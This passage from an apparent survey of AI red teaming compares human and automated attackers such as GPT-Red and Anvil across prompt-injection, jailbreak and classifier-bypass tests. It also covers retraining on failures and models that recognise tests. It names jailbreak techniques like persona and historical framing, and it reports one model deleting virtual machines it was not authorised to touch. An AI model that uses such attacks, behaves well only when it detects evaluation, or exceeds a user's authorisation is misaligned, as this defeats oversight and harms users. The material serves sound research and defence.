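The researchers still considered human red teamers "the most effective source" of attacks tailored to a defence, and wrote that experts routinely outperformed automated methods against language models. They contrasted this with image classifiers, where simple algorithms break defences far more effectively than a person could. The best kind of attacker may therefore depend on the target. An algorithm can change a pixel slightly and calculate whether the change helped, but words can't be varied so smoothly, and a small change of wording can have a large and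 unpredictable effect.

### GPT-Red and the missing details

In July 2026 OpenAI reported the largest gap between AI and people in these comparisons. It tested GPT-Red and human red teamers against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the prompt-injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. The scenarios and goals were different from those used to train GPT-Red, so it hadn't just memorised attacks that worked on them.

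The announcement doesn't give the number of people, the number of attempts they made or the time they had. It also doesn't specify whether the people broke 13% of the scenarios as a group or whether a typical person did. If 13% is an individual's rate and people's chances are independent, ten people would together break about 75% of the scenarios ($1-0.87^{10}$), which isn't far below GPT-Red's 84%. If hundreds of people broke only 13% between them, GPT-Red was much better.

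It is unclear whether the human attacks in OpenAI's comparison came from the original public contest or from new testers. OpenAI describes its arena as a replica. Participants in the original contest made almost 21,000 attempts per model on average and broke every model. Of their submissions, 12.8% succeeded, which is close to OpenAI's figure of 13%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the contest rate is based on submissions across all 13 models, while OpenAI's is based on scenarios for one model.

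GPT-Red also benefited from very expensive training, and OpenAI doesn't report comparable preparation for the human red teamers. A company that already has a trained attacker can reasonably ignore the training cost when choosing what to run next, but a comparison of how much each method finds for the same money has to include it.

In a smaller test, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general model that it had prompted to act as an attacker, on ten scenarios in which a coding agent might leak private data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process). Its specialised training therefore gave it an advantage over a recent general model, though ten scenarios give only a rough measurement.

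The result doesn't support the broad claim in the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* that this is "working better than humans ever did". Nine months earlier, people in the contest for *The Attacker Moves Second* had succeeded in every scenario, although they faced different defences.

### Anthropic's bounty questions

Anthropic had aimed to develop, by 1 January 2027, an automated method that would outperform the combined contributions of the hundreds of participants in its jailbreak bug bounty. This comparison favours people because it pools their contributions.

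On 19 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It compared its new system with people who had taken part in bounties between 20 April and 11 September, trying to get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. For each of 24 pairings of eight test questions with three generations of classifier, Anthropic compared the system's most severe jailbreak with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 comparisons and tied in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

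The AI was compared with the best submission from any participant, so a misleading average can't explain its win, though it might explain the result in OpenAI's comparison. The 24 pairs are not fully independent, because the same eight questions appear three times and an approach that works on one classifier may work on another. Still, the AI won or tied on all eight questions, which is a strong result.

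Anthropic also designed the test and decided that its system had passed. Outsiders would have trouble checking this, because Anthropic's published rules require bounty participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bar them from revealing the test questions, the details of the safeguards or, without permission, any jailbreaks. There are good reasons to keep such material private, but the public therefore has only Anthropic's account of how severe each side's findings were.

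In November Anthropic published a longer account and named the system Anvil. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account, people in one of the biology bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

Comparing Anvil's 24 to 48 hours with 430 hours of human labour would be misleading, because Anvil's figure is elapsed time and many copies of Claude worked in parallel. With the number of requests held constant, which is a better comparison, Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average. Three of Anvil's universal jailbreaks, which work on several questions with only small changes, also had higher average and worst-case severity than the best two that people had submitted.

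### People tried more kinds of approach

Researchers also measured the variety of the attacks, which is rarely done, by having Claude sort samples of the attack records from the biology tests into 54 kinds of strategy.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

People used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. If Anthropic had relied on Anvil alone, a third of the strategies would have been missing from these records. But Anvil usually carried out the shared strategies better, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

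This looks much like the hospital example, in which people broke more scenarios and the AI succeeded more often. But several strategies may exploit the same mistake in a classifier, and the counts depend on the samples and on how Claude defined the categories. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start with, so some of the overlap might reflect ideas that people supplied. The 18 human strategies may have revealed failures that Anvil missed, or they may mostly have been less effective ways to cause the same failures. The scores suggest that many were less effective, but with a median of 0.38, a few may still be good.

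### When nine successes don't count

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside cybersecurity experts, using six tasks and four versions of the target, which again made 24 pairs. The target had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without triggering its safeguards. The experts tried 22 pairs and reported success in 11. According to 智东西, Anthropic rejected nine of these successes because the experts had used other models, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairs, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

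The experts' success rate is therefore 50% by their own count and 9% by Anthropic's. Anthropic's rule makes sense for testing whether someone can get the protected model to do all the harmful work itself. It makes less sense for estimating what a real attacker could achieve, since they would use whatever models were available. Anvil won under either definition, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which one is used. The comparison would be unfair if the experts planned their work without knowing about the stricter rule, and 智东西 doesn't mention whether they knew.

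In a third test, the goal was to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

This ratio compares one waiting time with another, so it is very imprecise. Suppose each request has a constant, independent chance of success, $p_A$ for Anvil and $p_H$ for the people. When both chances are small, the waiting times are roughly exponential, and a 95% confidence interval for $p_A/p_H$ runs from

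$$235\times\frac{0.025}{0.975}\approx 6 \quad\text{to}\quad 235\times\frac{0.975}{0.025}\approx 9{,}000.$$

Anvil very probably was more efficient, but the factor of 235 shouldn't be taken literally, especially because real requests aren't independent. More reliable evidence is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by 102,200 requests. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe.

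The human experts had clearly automated much of their work as well. They took just over 27 hours to find the first leak, sending about one request per second, which is too fast to type by hand, and they eventually sent about two million requests. This test therefore compares experts using programs with an AI system that can revise its own approach. It is almost the opposite of Crucible, where the people using programs were on the winning side.

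### The comparisons together

The table gives the results with the unit each comparison used. "Automated" covers everything from a user's script to a specially trained attacker.

| Comparison | Unit | People | Automated | Effort | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2024 | Harmful request | Over 70% | Single digits | About five prompts per successful conversation; single messages for automation | People had more turns and could adapt |
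| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | User and challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% | Chosen by each user | Skill and persistence |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | Scenario, of 29 | 100% as a group; 75% for the best person | 69% | Over 500 people in the contest; one search method | Pooled attempts, and a stricter rule for people |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Scenario | 13% | 84% | Not given | Unclear human unit; unequal practice |
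| Anthropic, biology, 2026 | Question and classifier, of 24 | 0 wins, 1 tie | 23 wins, 1 tie | Weeks to months; 24 to 48 hours for AI | Anthropic designed and judged the test |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity, 2026 | Task and target | 11 of 22, or 2 under the strict rule | 24 of 24 | Up to 3.5 hours per pair for AI to succeed first | Definition of success |
| Anthropic, hidden reasoning, 2026 | Requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 | About 2.04 million requests in all; 132,000 for AI | One first success on each side |

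The percentages within a column aren't directly comparable because they don't all measure the same thing. For example, people's 100% in 2025 and 13% in 2026 involve different targets and rules, and one may be for a group and the other for individuals.

Most of the comparisons also favour the kind of red teaming their publishers had an interest in. Scale AI did red teaming with people for commercial clients, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing systems they had built. *The Attacker Moves Second* is a partial exception, since its researchers built the automated search that lost to the human red teamers, but two of the researchers came from HackAPrompt, which runs contests for human red teamers. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to want a comparison run by someone with no stake in the result.

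### Better attackers, harder tasks

The clearest evidence that automated attackers have improved comes from a comparison that didn't include people. Anthropic gave Anvil and its best earlier system similar budgets on the same 124 cybersecurity tasks. The earlier system completed 75 (60%) and Anvil completed 118 (95%). The earlier system could already go back and retry part of a conversation, but it lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores and for exploring more complex strategies.

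Part of the improvement comes from the underlying models. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger version of Claude. OpenAI expected the same of the attacker it trained for its browser agent, because better reasoning and planning should also make a model better at attacking. Automated red teaming had a different weakness in 2024, when OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known attacks or came up with new ones that didn't work.

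The tasks have also changed in a way that favours AI. Scale AI's successful conversations contained about five prompts. On the hardest of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks, Anvil sent the target an average of about 2,800 messages per task. A person would need a lot of patience or a program to do this. Safeguards increased the number of messages needed by as much as 28 times. As safeguards improve, people with a fixed number of hours will find less, while testers can run more copies of an AI system. The gap between people and AI would then widen even if the quality of their ideas did not change.

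Different counting explains some of the apparent reversal, especially between the 2025 contest and OpenAI's result. It can't explain all of it, because Anvil beat the best submissions from a whole group of people. The best automated attackers are probably now better than most people, and often better than groups of them, at reaching an already specified goal. How much better is much less certain. A good test, which none of these comparisons ran, would give the 2025 search, a 2026 attacker and the same group of people the same scenarios and cost limits, then report both individual and group results.

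The advantage also depends on using a model that will write attacks. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for the model that Anvil used to write attacks, the safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions, and 85% at the first request. The results therefore apply to a developer that can switch off its own model's safeguards. An outside tester with an ordinary account might get almost no results from the same design, so human red teamers could still be the better choice for that tester.

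### Goals chosen in advance

All of these comparisons used goals chosen in advance: HarmBench's list of harmful requests, Crucible's challenges, and the eight bounty questions Anthropic wrote. They measure how well people and AI reach a known goal, not how well they notice failures that nobody asked them to look for, as outside testers did when they heard GPT-4o imitate their voices. An attacker could win all 24 of Anthropic's biology comparisons and still be poor at noticing such failures.

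Nearly all the tests also concern adversaries rather than natural shift, and there are reasons to doubt that the ranking would carry over. A program can often check whether an agent leaked a file or a model revealed a secret, which gives an automated attacker quick feedback on thousands of attempts. Checking whether the hospital's assistant has misunderstood a daughter's message about her mother is harder, and a nurse may need to read each exchange. The testers would also have to judge which messages real people are likely to send, which is unnecessary in an adversarial test because one strange prompt that works is enough.

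A comparison for natural shift could start before the hospital opens its new clinic. Nurses and an AI system would get the same assistant, records and budget, and each side would list the kinds of ordinary message it expected the assistant to get wrong. A few months after the clinic opened, clinicians who didn't know which side had made each prediction could check a random sample of real messages, including those neither side had flagged.

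## Whether repairs hold in conditions the red team did not test

A developer who learns of a failure usually trains the model on it. Suppose the hospital's red team has found 200 urgent messages from relatives that the assistant marked as routine. Engineers add them to the training data, labelled as urgent, and the retrained assistant sorts all 200 correctly. It may no longer rely on urgent messages describing the writer's own symptoms. But if most of the 200 begin with "Mum" or "Dad", it may only have learned to mark messages with those words as urgent, which would produce the same score.

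In the earlier notation, the red team's messages come from a distribution $\hat q$. Retraining lowers $R_{\hat q}$, but it may not lower $R_1$, the loss the hospital cares about, which is measured on messages that arrive after the new clinic opens. To find out what the assistant learned, the hospital needs tests for which the two explanations predict different results.

| New test | If the assumption has gone | If the assistant only recognises the red team's messages |
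|---|---|---|
| More urgent messages from the same red team | Passes | Probably passes |
| Urgent messages from neighbours, carers and teachers | Passes | Fails |
| Routine messages from relatives ("Mum would like a later appointment") | Marks them routine | Marks many of them urgent |
| Attacks by new testers who can study the repaired assistant | Failures are hard to find | New failures turn up quickly |
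| A random sample of real messages from the new clinic | Accuracy improves | Accuracy barely changes |

The first test takes the least effort but does little to show which of the two explanations is correct. The third is easy to forget because a red team collects failures and has no reason to keep messages that the assistant handled properly.

### Questions written to fool a model

The cleanest experiment on this used models that are long obsolete. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether questions that people write to fool a model make better training data than ordinary questions.

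1. They had 741 crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question was a phrase in the passage.
2. They assigned the workers at random to three groups. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that a particular model (BERT or ELECTRA) got wrong, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model to beat.
3. From passages where somebody had fooled BERT, they built three training sets of 11,330 questions each. One held only questions that had fooled BERT, one held a random selection of the BERT group's questions whether or not they had worked, and one held ordinary questions.
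4. They trained several models on each set, then tested them on three older collections of adversarial questions and on 12 other question-answering datasets.

The table shows average results for one of those models, RoBERTa. Each figure is the percentage of questions the model answered exactly right. The "existing data" are 23,100 ordinary questions from an earlier dataset.

| Training data | Three adversarial collections | Twelve other datasets |
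|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| All attempts to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Successful attempts only | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Existing data alone | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Existing data and ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Existing data and all attempts | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing data and successful attempts only | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions, including ones that different people had written to fool different models, but generally not elsewhere. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on 9 of the 12 other datasets. DROP, whose question writers had also been asked for questions that a model would get wrong, was an exception. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on all attempted adversarial questions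 and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

This is probably because the bonus changed what people asked about. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A model trained only on its predecessor's failures is therefore trained on an unrepresentative sample of the task.

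Mixing in other data prevented most of the drop in performance on other datasets, as long as the adversarial questions included failed attempts. With only successful attempts, RoBERTa's average on those datasets fell to 42.2, below the 46.6 it had achieved with no new data. This is worrying for red teams, which mostly hand over their successful attempts. The result comes from small models and one kind of task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. The robot arm that improved under red and green light after practice under blue light had also trained on mixed data, 80% of it old.

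### Questions written by a machine

Paying people to write questions that fool a model is expensive. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used a language model to write them instead. The model was trained on a mixture of ordinary questions and human-written adversarial ones, then wrote a question for each likely answer in a passage. Six question-answering models then answered each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the question kept that answer. If fewer did, but at least two agreed on an answer, that answer replaced the intended one. All other questions were discarded.

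On one adversarial test set, a model trained only on machine-written questions scored 21.2 points lower than one trained on human-written questions. Careful filtering narrowed the gap to 6.6 points.

The machine-written questions worked much better as an addition to the human-written ones. The researchers trained a model on 314,811 machine-written questions and then on the human-written ones. Crowdworkers who tried to fool it succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the machine-written questions. The workers could see the model's answers and adjust, so this resembles the fourth test in the hospital's table and is better evidence than a replay of old questions. Scores also rose on 9 of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used. Adding another 1.5 million machine-written questions didn't help against people, who fooled that version 12.3% of the time.

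The two studies use different baselines, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether adversarial data helps outside adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues compared adversarial questions with the same number of ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues compared a model that had extra questions with one that had none, so part of the benefit may have come from extra practice of any kind. A model given 314,811 ordinary machine-written questions instead would have settled this, but their four final models did not include one.

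More recent experiments compare fixed attackers with attackers that keep learning. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), models trained against a changing attacker were more robust on safety benchmarks than models trained against a fixed one, by 65.5% on one benchmark. In small trials before they built GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues also found that a defender trained against an attacker that was still learning became more robust to held-out direct injections than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its attacks. This makes sense if a fixed attacker has a limited repertoire that the defender can learn to recognise. However, these comparisons include no human-written data, so they don't show whether the 2021 finding that human attacks were worth more per question still holds.

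### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

Defences that look nearly perfect against a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers could adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* showed for 12 defences. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that GPT-Red wrote, partly to avoid this problem.

A direct prompt injection is a chat message that tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions, failed one-sixth as often on its hardest benchmark of these attacks as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reported that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

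The first result is a ratio without the underlying rates, so it could describe a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The second comes from GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 during the test, which makes the test much harder than a replay of earlier attacks. But it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it had no chance in training to learn which attacks work on the repaired model.

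OpenAI ran several other tests, and they differ in how far they depart from the training attacks.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Scenarios from the public contest | GPT-Red, with repeated tries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strongest attacks, unused datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89% |
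| Fake reasoning | An early version of GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9% |
| Old attacks from the public contest | People | Resisted all of them |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Strategies from OpenAI's internal red teaming | Similar to GPT-5.5 |

The third row is the most informative about generalisation, although GPT-Red wrote these attacks too. Wallace and colleagues ranked sets of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area out of training, along with all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests, so it had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. It still failed on between 11% and nearly half of the attacks, depending on the test. Some of these failures were errors in the automatic scoring, and the researchers had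 picked many of the attacks for their strength, but the 0.05% alone would still give a very different impression.

The fourth row covers attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, so that it mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them. The improvement is very large, but OpenAI had known about this kind of attack for some time and had trained several models against it.

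Only two tests used attacks from outside OpenAI's own red teaming. One replayed the successful human attacks from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. The other used Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which people try to get past a model's password check, and GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1. Both sets of attacks are independent of GPT-Red, which is a strength, but they are fixed, and the people who wrote them were studying other models. A stronger test would let a new group of people, or an attacker trained against GPT-5.6, attack the model for as long as the original contest lasted.

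Wallace and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen attacks with GPT-5.6's responses, and some of the model's written reasoning hints at what it learned. In one response, it reasoned that it should ignore an instruction because it came from a tool's output, which it called "untrusted". This is the right rule, and it would also cover an injection that looked normal. In another, it noted "weird injected tool output instructions" and ignored them. A model that relies on instructions looking weird could miss a well-disguised attack. The examples are too few to show which habit is more common, and a model's written reasoning may not determine its behaviour.

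The repair didn't extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes tests in which an attacker probes the model and escalates over a whole conversation to get harmful help. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns, so this result is expected if training against attacks mainly improves robustness to similar ones. OpenAI calls its jailbreak scores provisional.

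Training on failures can also teach a model the wrong behavior if the scoring is wrong. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker found it could win by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the scoring program counted Chinese characters as violations. A defender trained on many such "failures" might learn to avoid answering in Chinese. OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 had begun to refuse legitimate requests and found its normal abilities unaffected, though the announcement gives no figures for this.

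### When a model can recognise a test

A model might also pass new tests because it recognises them as tests, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that some models can. Let $p$ be the failure rate in real use and $r$ the share of tests that the model recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises hard and easy tests equally often, the measured failure rate is

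$$m=(1-r)\,p.$$

Suppose a repair cuts the measured failure rate $m$ from 10% to 2%. The model may now fail in 2% of real cases and recognise none of the tests, or it may still fail in 10% of real cases and recognise 80% of the tests. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these possibilities, because both give an $m$ of 2%. The tester has to lower the recognition rate $r$ by making the tests look like real use, and see whether $m$ rises.

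One way to do this is to start from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its deployment as follows:

1. It drew a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models.
2. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. An automatic judge labelled the new replies for violations of OpenAI's policies.
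4. The share of violations became the forecast for real use.

For example, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. Overall, it predicted about as many violations as with GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content was the only category with a clear increase, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while poor responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI made many of these comparisons and used a lenient threshold, so one or both changes could be due to chance.

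OpenAI tested the method's accuracy by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with what the model had done. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for policy violations and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. These errors are small for such rare events, but the test shows only how well the simulation reproduces a model whose behaviour is already known. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

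The method also can't show how a conversation would have gone if GPT-5.6 had written the earlier replies, because only the last reply is new. It leaves out conversations with images and users who withheld their data. And it can only test past conversations. The hospital could learn a lot by replaying last month's messages through its repaired assistant, but those messages would include none from the new clinic's patients.

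Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. For coding sessions inside OpenAI, another model simulated the tools, with access to the original code and a record of the original session. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42% of the time, when 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This is an encouraging, though indirect, check on $r$, since comparing two sessions side by side should be easier than noticing that a single session is fake. But the simulator was that realistic partly because it could copy a real session, and it would have less information about a situation that nobody had encountered yet.

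The simulated sessions predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff began using the model, though the absolute rate was low. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted files. The case involved no attacker or injected instruction, so training against GPT-Red would not obviously have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol was more robust than GPT-5.5 to malicious text but less reliable about staying within an ordinary user's instructions.

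### Old errors and new ones

Real conversations can also mislead if testers select them for their failures. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors much less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall in those conversations. Counting only the reported errors would have greatly overstated the improvement. Some of the difference also comes from how the set was selected, because it contains only questions that older models had already got wrong.

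A model can also do worse in tests than in use. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and tested it in long conversations with simulated users who talked about self-harm. In these tests, 9.9% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Yet when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies on this subject. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed a weakness that real users rarely trigger. The trial with real users may also have been too small, or its monitoring too coarse, to detect a rare problem. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

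### Are people's tests more realistic?

The evidence on whether tests written by people look more like real use than tests written by AI is indirect and mixed. The bonus led Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers away from ordinary questions. One asked for "the number in the passage that is one digit less than the largest number", which an encyclopedia reader would have no reason to ask. The questions that Perez and colleagues' model wrote in bulk were themselves offensive much less often than those written by paid human adversaries, and in that respect were probably closer to what most users ask.

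AI-written tests are artificial in their own way. When Bartolo and colleagues inspected samples of 30 machine-written questions, 93% were valid when the model that wrote them had been trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions, but only 77% when it had been trained on adversarial ones alone. Most of the faulty questions didn't match their intended answers. Wallace and colleagues had to add a filter to their jailbreak training to reject attacks that didn't resemble a plausible user's conversation, because rewarding an attacker only for success doesn't train it to sound like a user.

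In these examples, the tester's goal seems to matter more than whether the tester was human. A person paid a bonus for finding failures and an AI attacker rewarded for finding them both drift towards unusual inputs. None of these studies compared the realism of human-written and AI-written tests. The hospital could do that cheaply by mixing messages from its nurses, a language model and real patients, removing the names, and asking both experienced staff and the assistant's underlying model to pick out the patients' messages. The staff's answers would show which tests resemble real messages, and the model's answers would show which ones it could recognise as tests.

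## How to divide the work between people and AI

The hospital's nurses could find one message that the assistant gets wrong and have a language model write 200 more like it. Or the model could write all the candidate messages and the nurses could judge them, or the nurses and the model could take turns. These arrangements use people's time differently and introduce errors at different points.

### People find a failure and AI multiplies it

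In the first arrangement, a person finds a failure and explains what is wrong. A model uses the example and the explanation to write similar cases, somebody labels them with the right answers, and the whole set goes to the target model. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) describes an early medical version, which started from known failures of Med-PaLM 2. People wrote 150 new questions based on those failures, and a language model wrote 3,558. Physicians and health equity experts rated a set that included only 661 of the language model's questions, so judging may already have become the bottleneck.

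The variations can copy the wrong feature of the original. Given "Mum hasn't been herself since the new tablets", a model might write 200 messages about mothers and tablets and none from a neighbour. The original label may also be wrong for a variation. If the tablets become vitamins that Mum stopped taking last year, "routine" might be the right answer, and the hospital would wrongly record it as a failure.

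*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool that guards against both errors by keeping a person involved. The tool suggests inputs a model is likely to get wrong. The user marks a mistake and gives a reason, labels some similar cases the tool generates, and revises the model's instructions. The tool then reruns every case labelled so far.

Sixteen students used the tool to write moderation rules for online comments. In ten minutes they built test sets of 14.2 comments on average, compared with 7.9 without AI help. The resulting models also matched the students' own labels better on 20 new comments, with an F1 score of 0.69 instead of 0.56. F1 combines the share of bad comments caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But the tool also suggested wording for the instructions, so the larger test sets may not explain the improvement.

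In simulations with scripted users, only 64% of the suggested inputs were real mistakes, so somebody has to check them. The reasons also seemed worth passing on, since one round of revision raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with the reasons and similar cases, and to 43% without them.

### AI proposes and people judge

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing a shopping chatbot. AI suggests attacks, flags possible failures and drafts a report, and the human auditor can accept, change or reject each of these. The auditor reads the chatbot's replies and decides what to try next without AI help. AI groups the finished reports by type, and the company's staff decide which findings matter.

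Seventy-one students, most of them new to red teaming, spent 12 minutes working with this help and 12 minutes without it. On average, 14.2% of a student's attacks succeeded with the help, compared with 4.0% without it. The help broadened individual searches more than the group's. Students tried 3.3 strategies on average instead of 2.5, but the class as a whole covered every strategy on the researchers' list in both conditions.

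The students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and when they had AI help they could see the AI's verdict. With that help, they rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when working alone. Some of the higher success rate may therefore come from more lenient judging. Judges who didn't know which attacks had received help could have separated the effect of lenient judging from any improvement in the attacks.

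People assigned to review an AI's work can stop checking it. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited, and one admitted to spending little time thinking about them. The AI flagged 275 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they can't have accepted most of its flags as successes. Their failure categories still matched the AI's in 264 of the 275 exchanges, perhaps only because nobody bothered to change the entries.

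### Personas and taking turns

People and AI can also alternate, each revising what the other produced. PersonaTeaming now works this way, but it began in September 2025 as an automated method. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) started with RainbowPlus, a successor to Samvelyan and colleagues' archive method. The attacking model rewrote each prompt as a particular character might. Some characters were experts in manipulation and others were ordinary users. In another version, a model invented characters to suit each prompt.

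The first study attacked GPT-4o with 2,000 prompts per method. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), averaged results over six target models. The success rate is the share of attacks that a judging model counted as successful, and a higher variety score means the prompts shared fewer words.

| Character | Success, GPT-4o | Variety, GPT-4o | Success, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
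| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% |

The historical revisionist persona did best, largely by setting requests in periods such as the 1920s. RainbowPlus already had a historical attack style, so this persona may mostly have made the attacker use a known trick more often. The ordinary-user personas are more relevant to natural shift, but they added little or nothing to the success rate. They could still have exposed different failures, but the variety score can't show this because it compares wording. Deng and colleagues also warn that the method isn't designed to imitate what real people with these backgrounds would do.

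In the follow-up, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas, let the AI rewrite prompts to match, and then edited the results or changed the persona. One practitioner described a product designer at a start-up, and the AI wrote a prompt asking for a speech against spending time on accessibility. The prompt worked, and the practitioner hadn't thought of the idea before.

Practitioners who edited the AI's prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Writing personas may not be harmful in itself, since the session lasted about half an hour and time spent on personas was time not spent editing. Everyone had also practised without personas first, so practice may explain some or all of the tool's apparent benefit.

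When people and AI take turns, each can introduce errors into the other's work. The AI can turn a person's description into a stereotype, and one practitioner thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders talking about a group. People can also start to imitate the AI, as some of Park and colleagues' students did after seeing a few of its suggestions.

### Mixed teams against people or AI alone

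No red-teaming study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a mixed team, people alone and AI alone the same budget. Park and colleagues didn't test AI alone, so we can't tell how much, if anything, their students added to the AI's suggestions.

The nearest comparison of AI, people and mixed teams comes from software planning. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026), AI alone identified 4 project risks, people alone 11 and a mixed team 13. The paper also reports these counts as 36.4%, 78.6% and 86.7% of the risks, which implies totals of 11, 14 and 15. The three conditions therefore seem to have had different lists of risks, and the mixed team's lead of two over people alone is too small to show that combining people and AI helped.

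Results from a security competition suggest the opposite. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 competitors and ran AI agents alone on the same 17 new challenges. The best of 12 agent set-ups would have come second, in about a fifth of the time and for $96. Poor prompting often held the human teams back. The agents' result is impressive, even though it was the best of 12, but most of the competitors studied were undergraduates. Each challenge also had a secret code that proved it was solved, so nobody had to judge harm.

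### Leaving nearly everything to AI

The case for giving AI nearly all the work has become much stronger since 2024. AI can run thousands of tests overnight, and recent automated attackers have outscored people at reaching set goals. If human reviewers mostly approve what the AI gives them, a company might reasonably ask why it should pay them.

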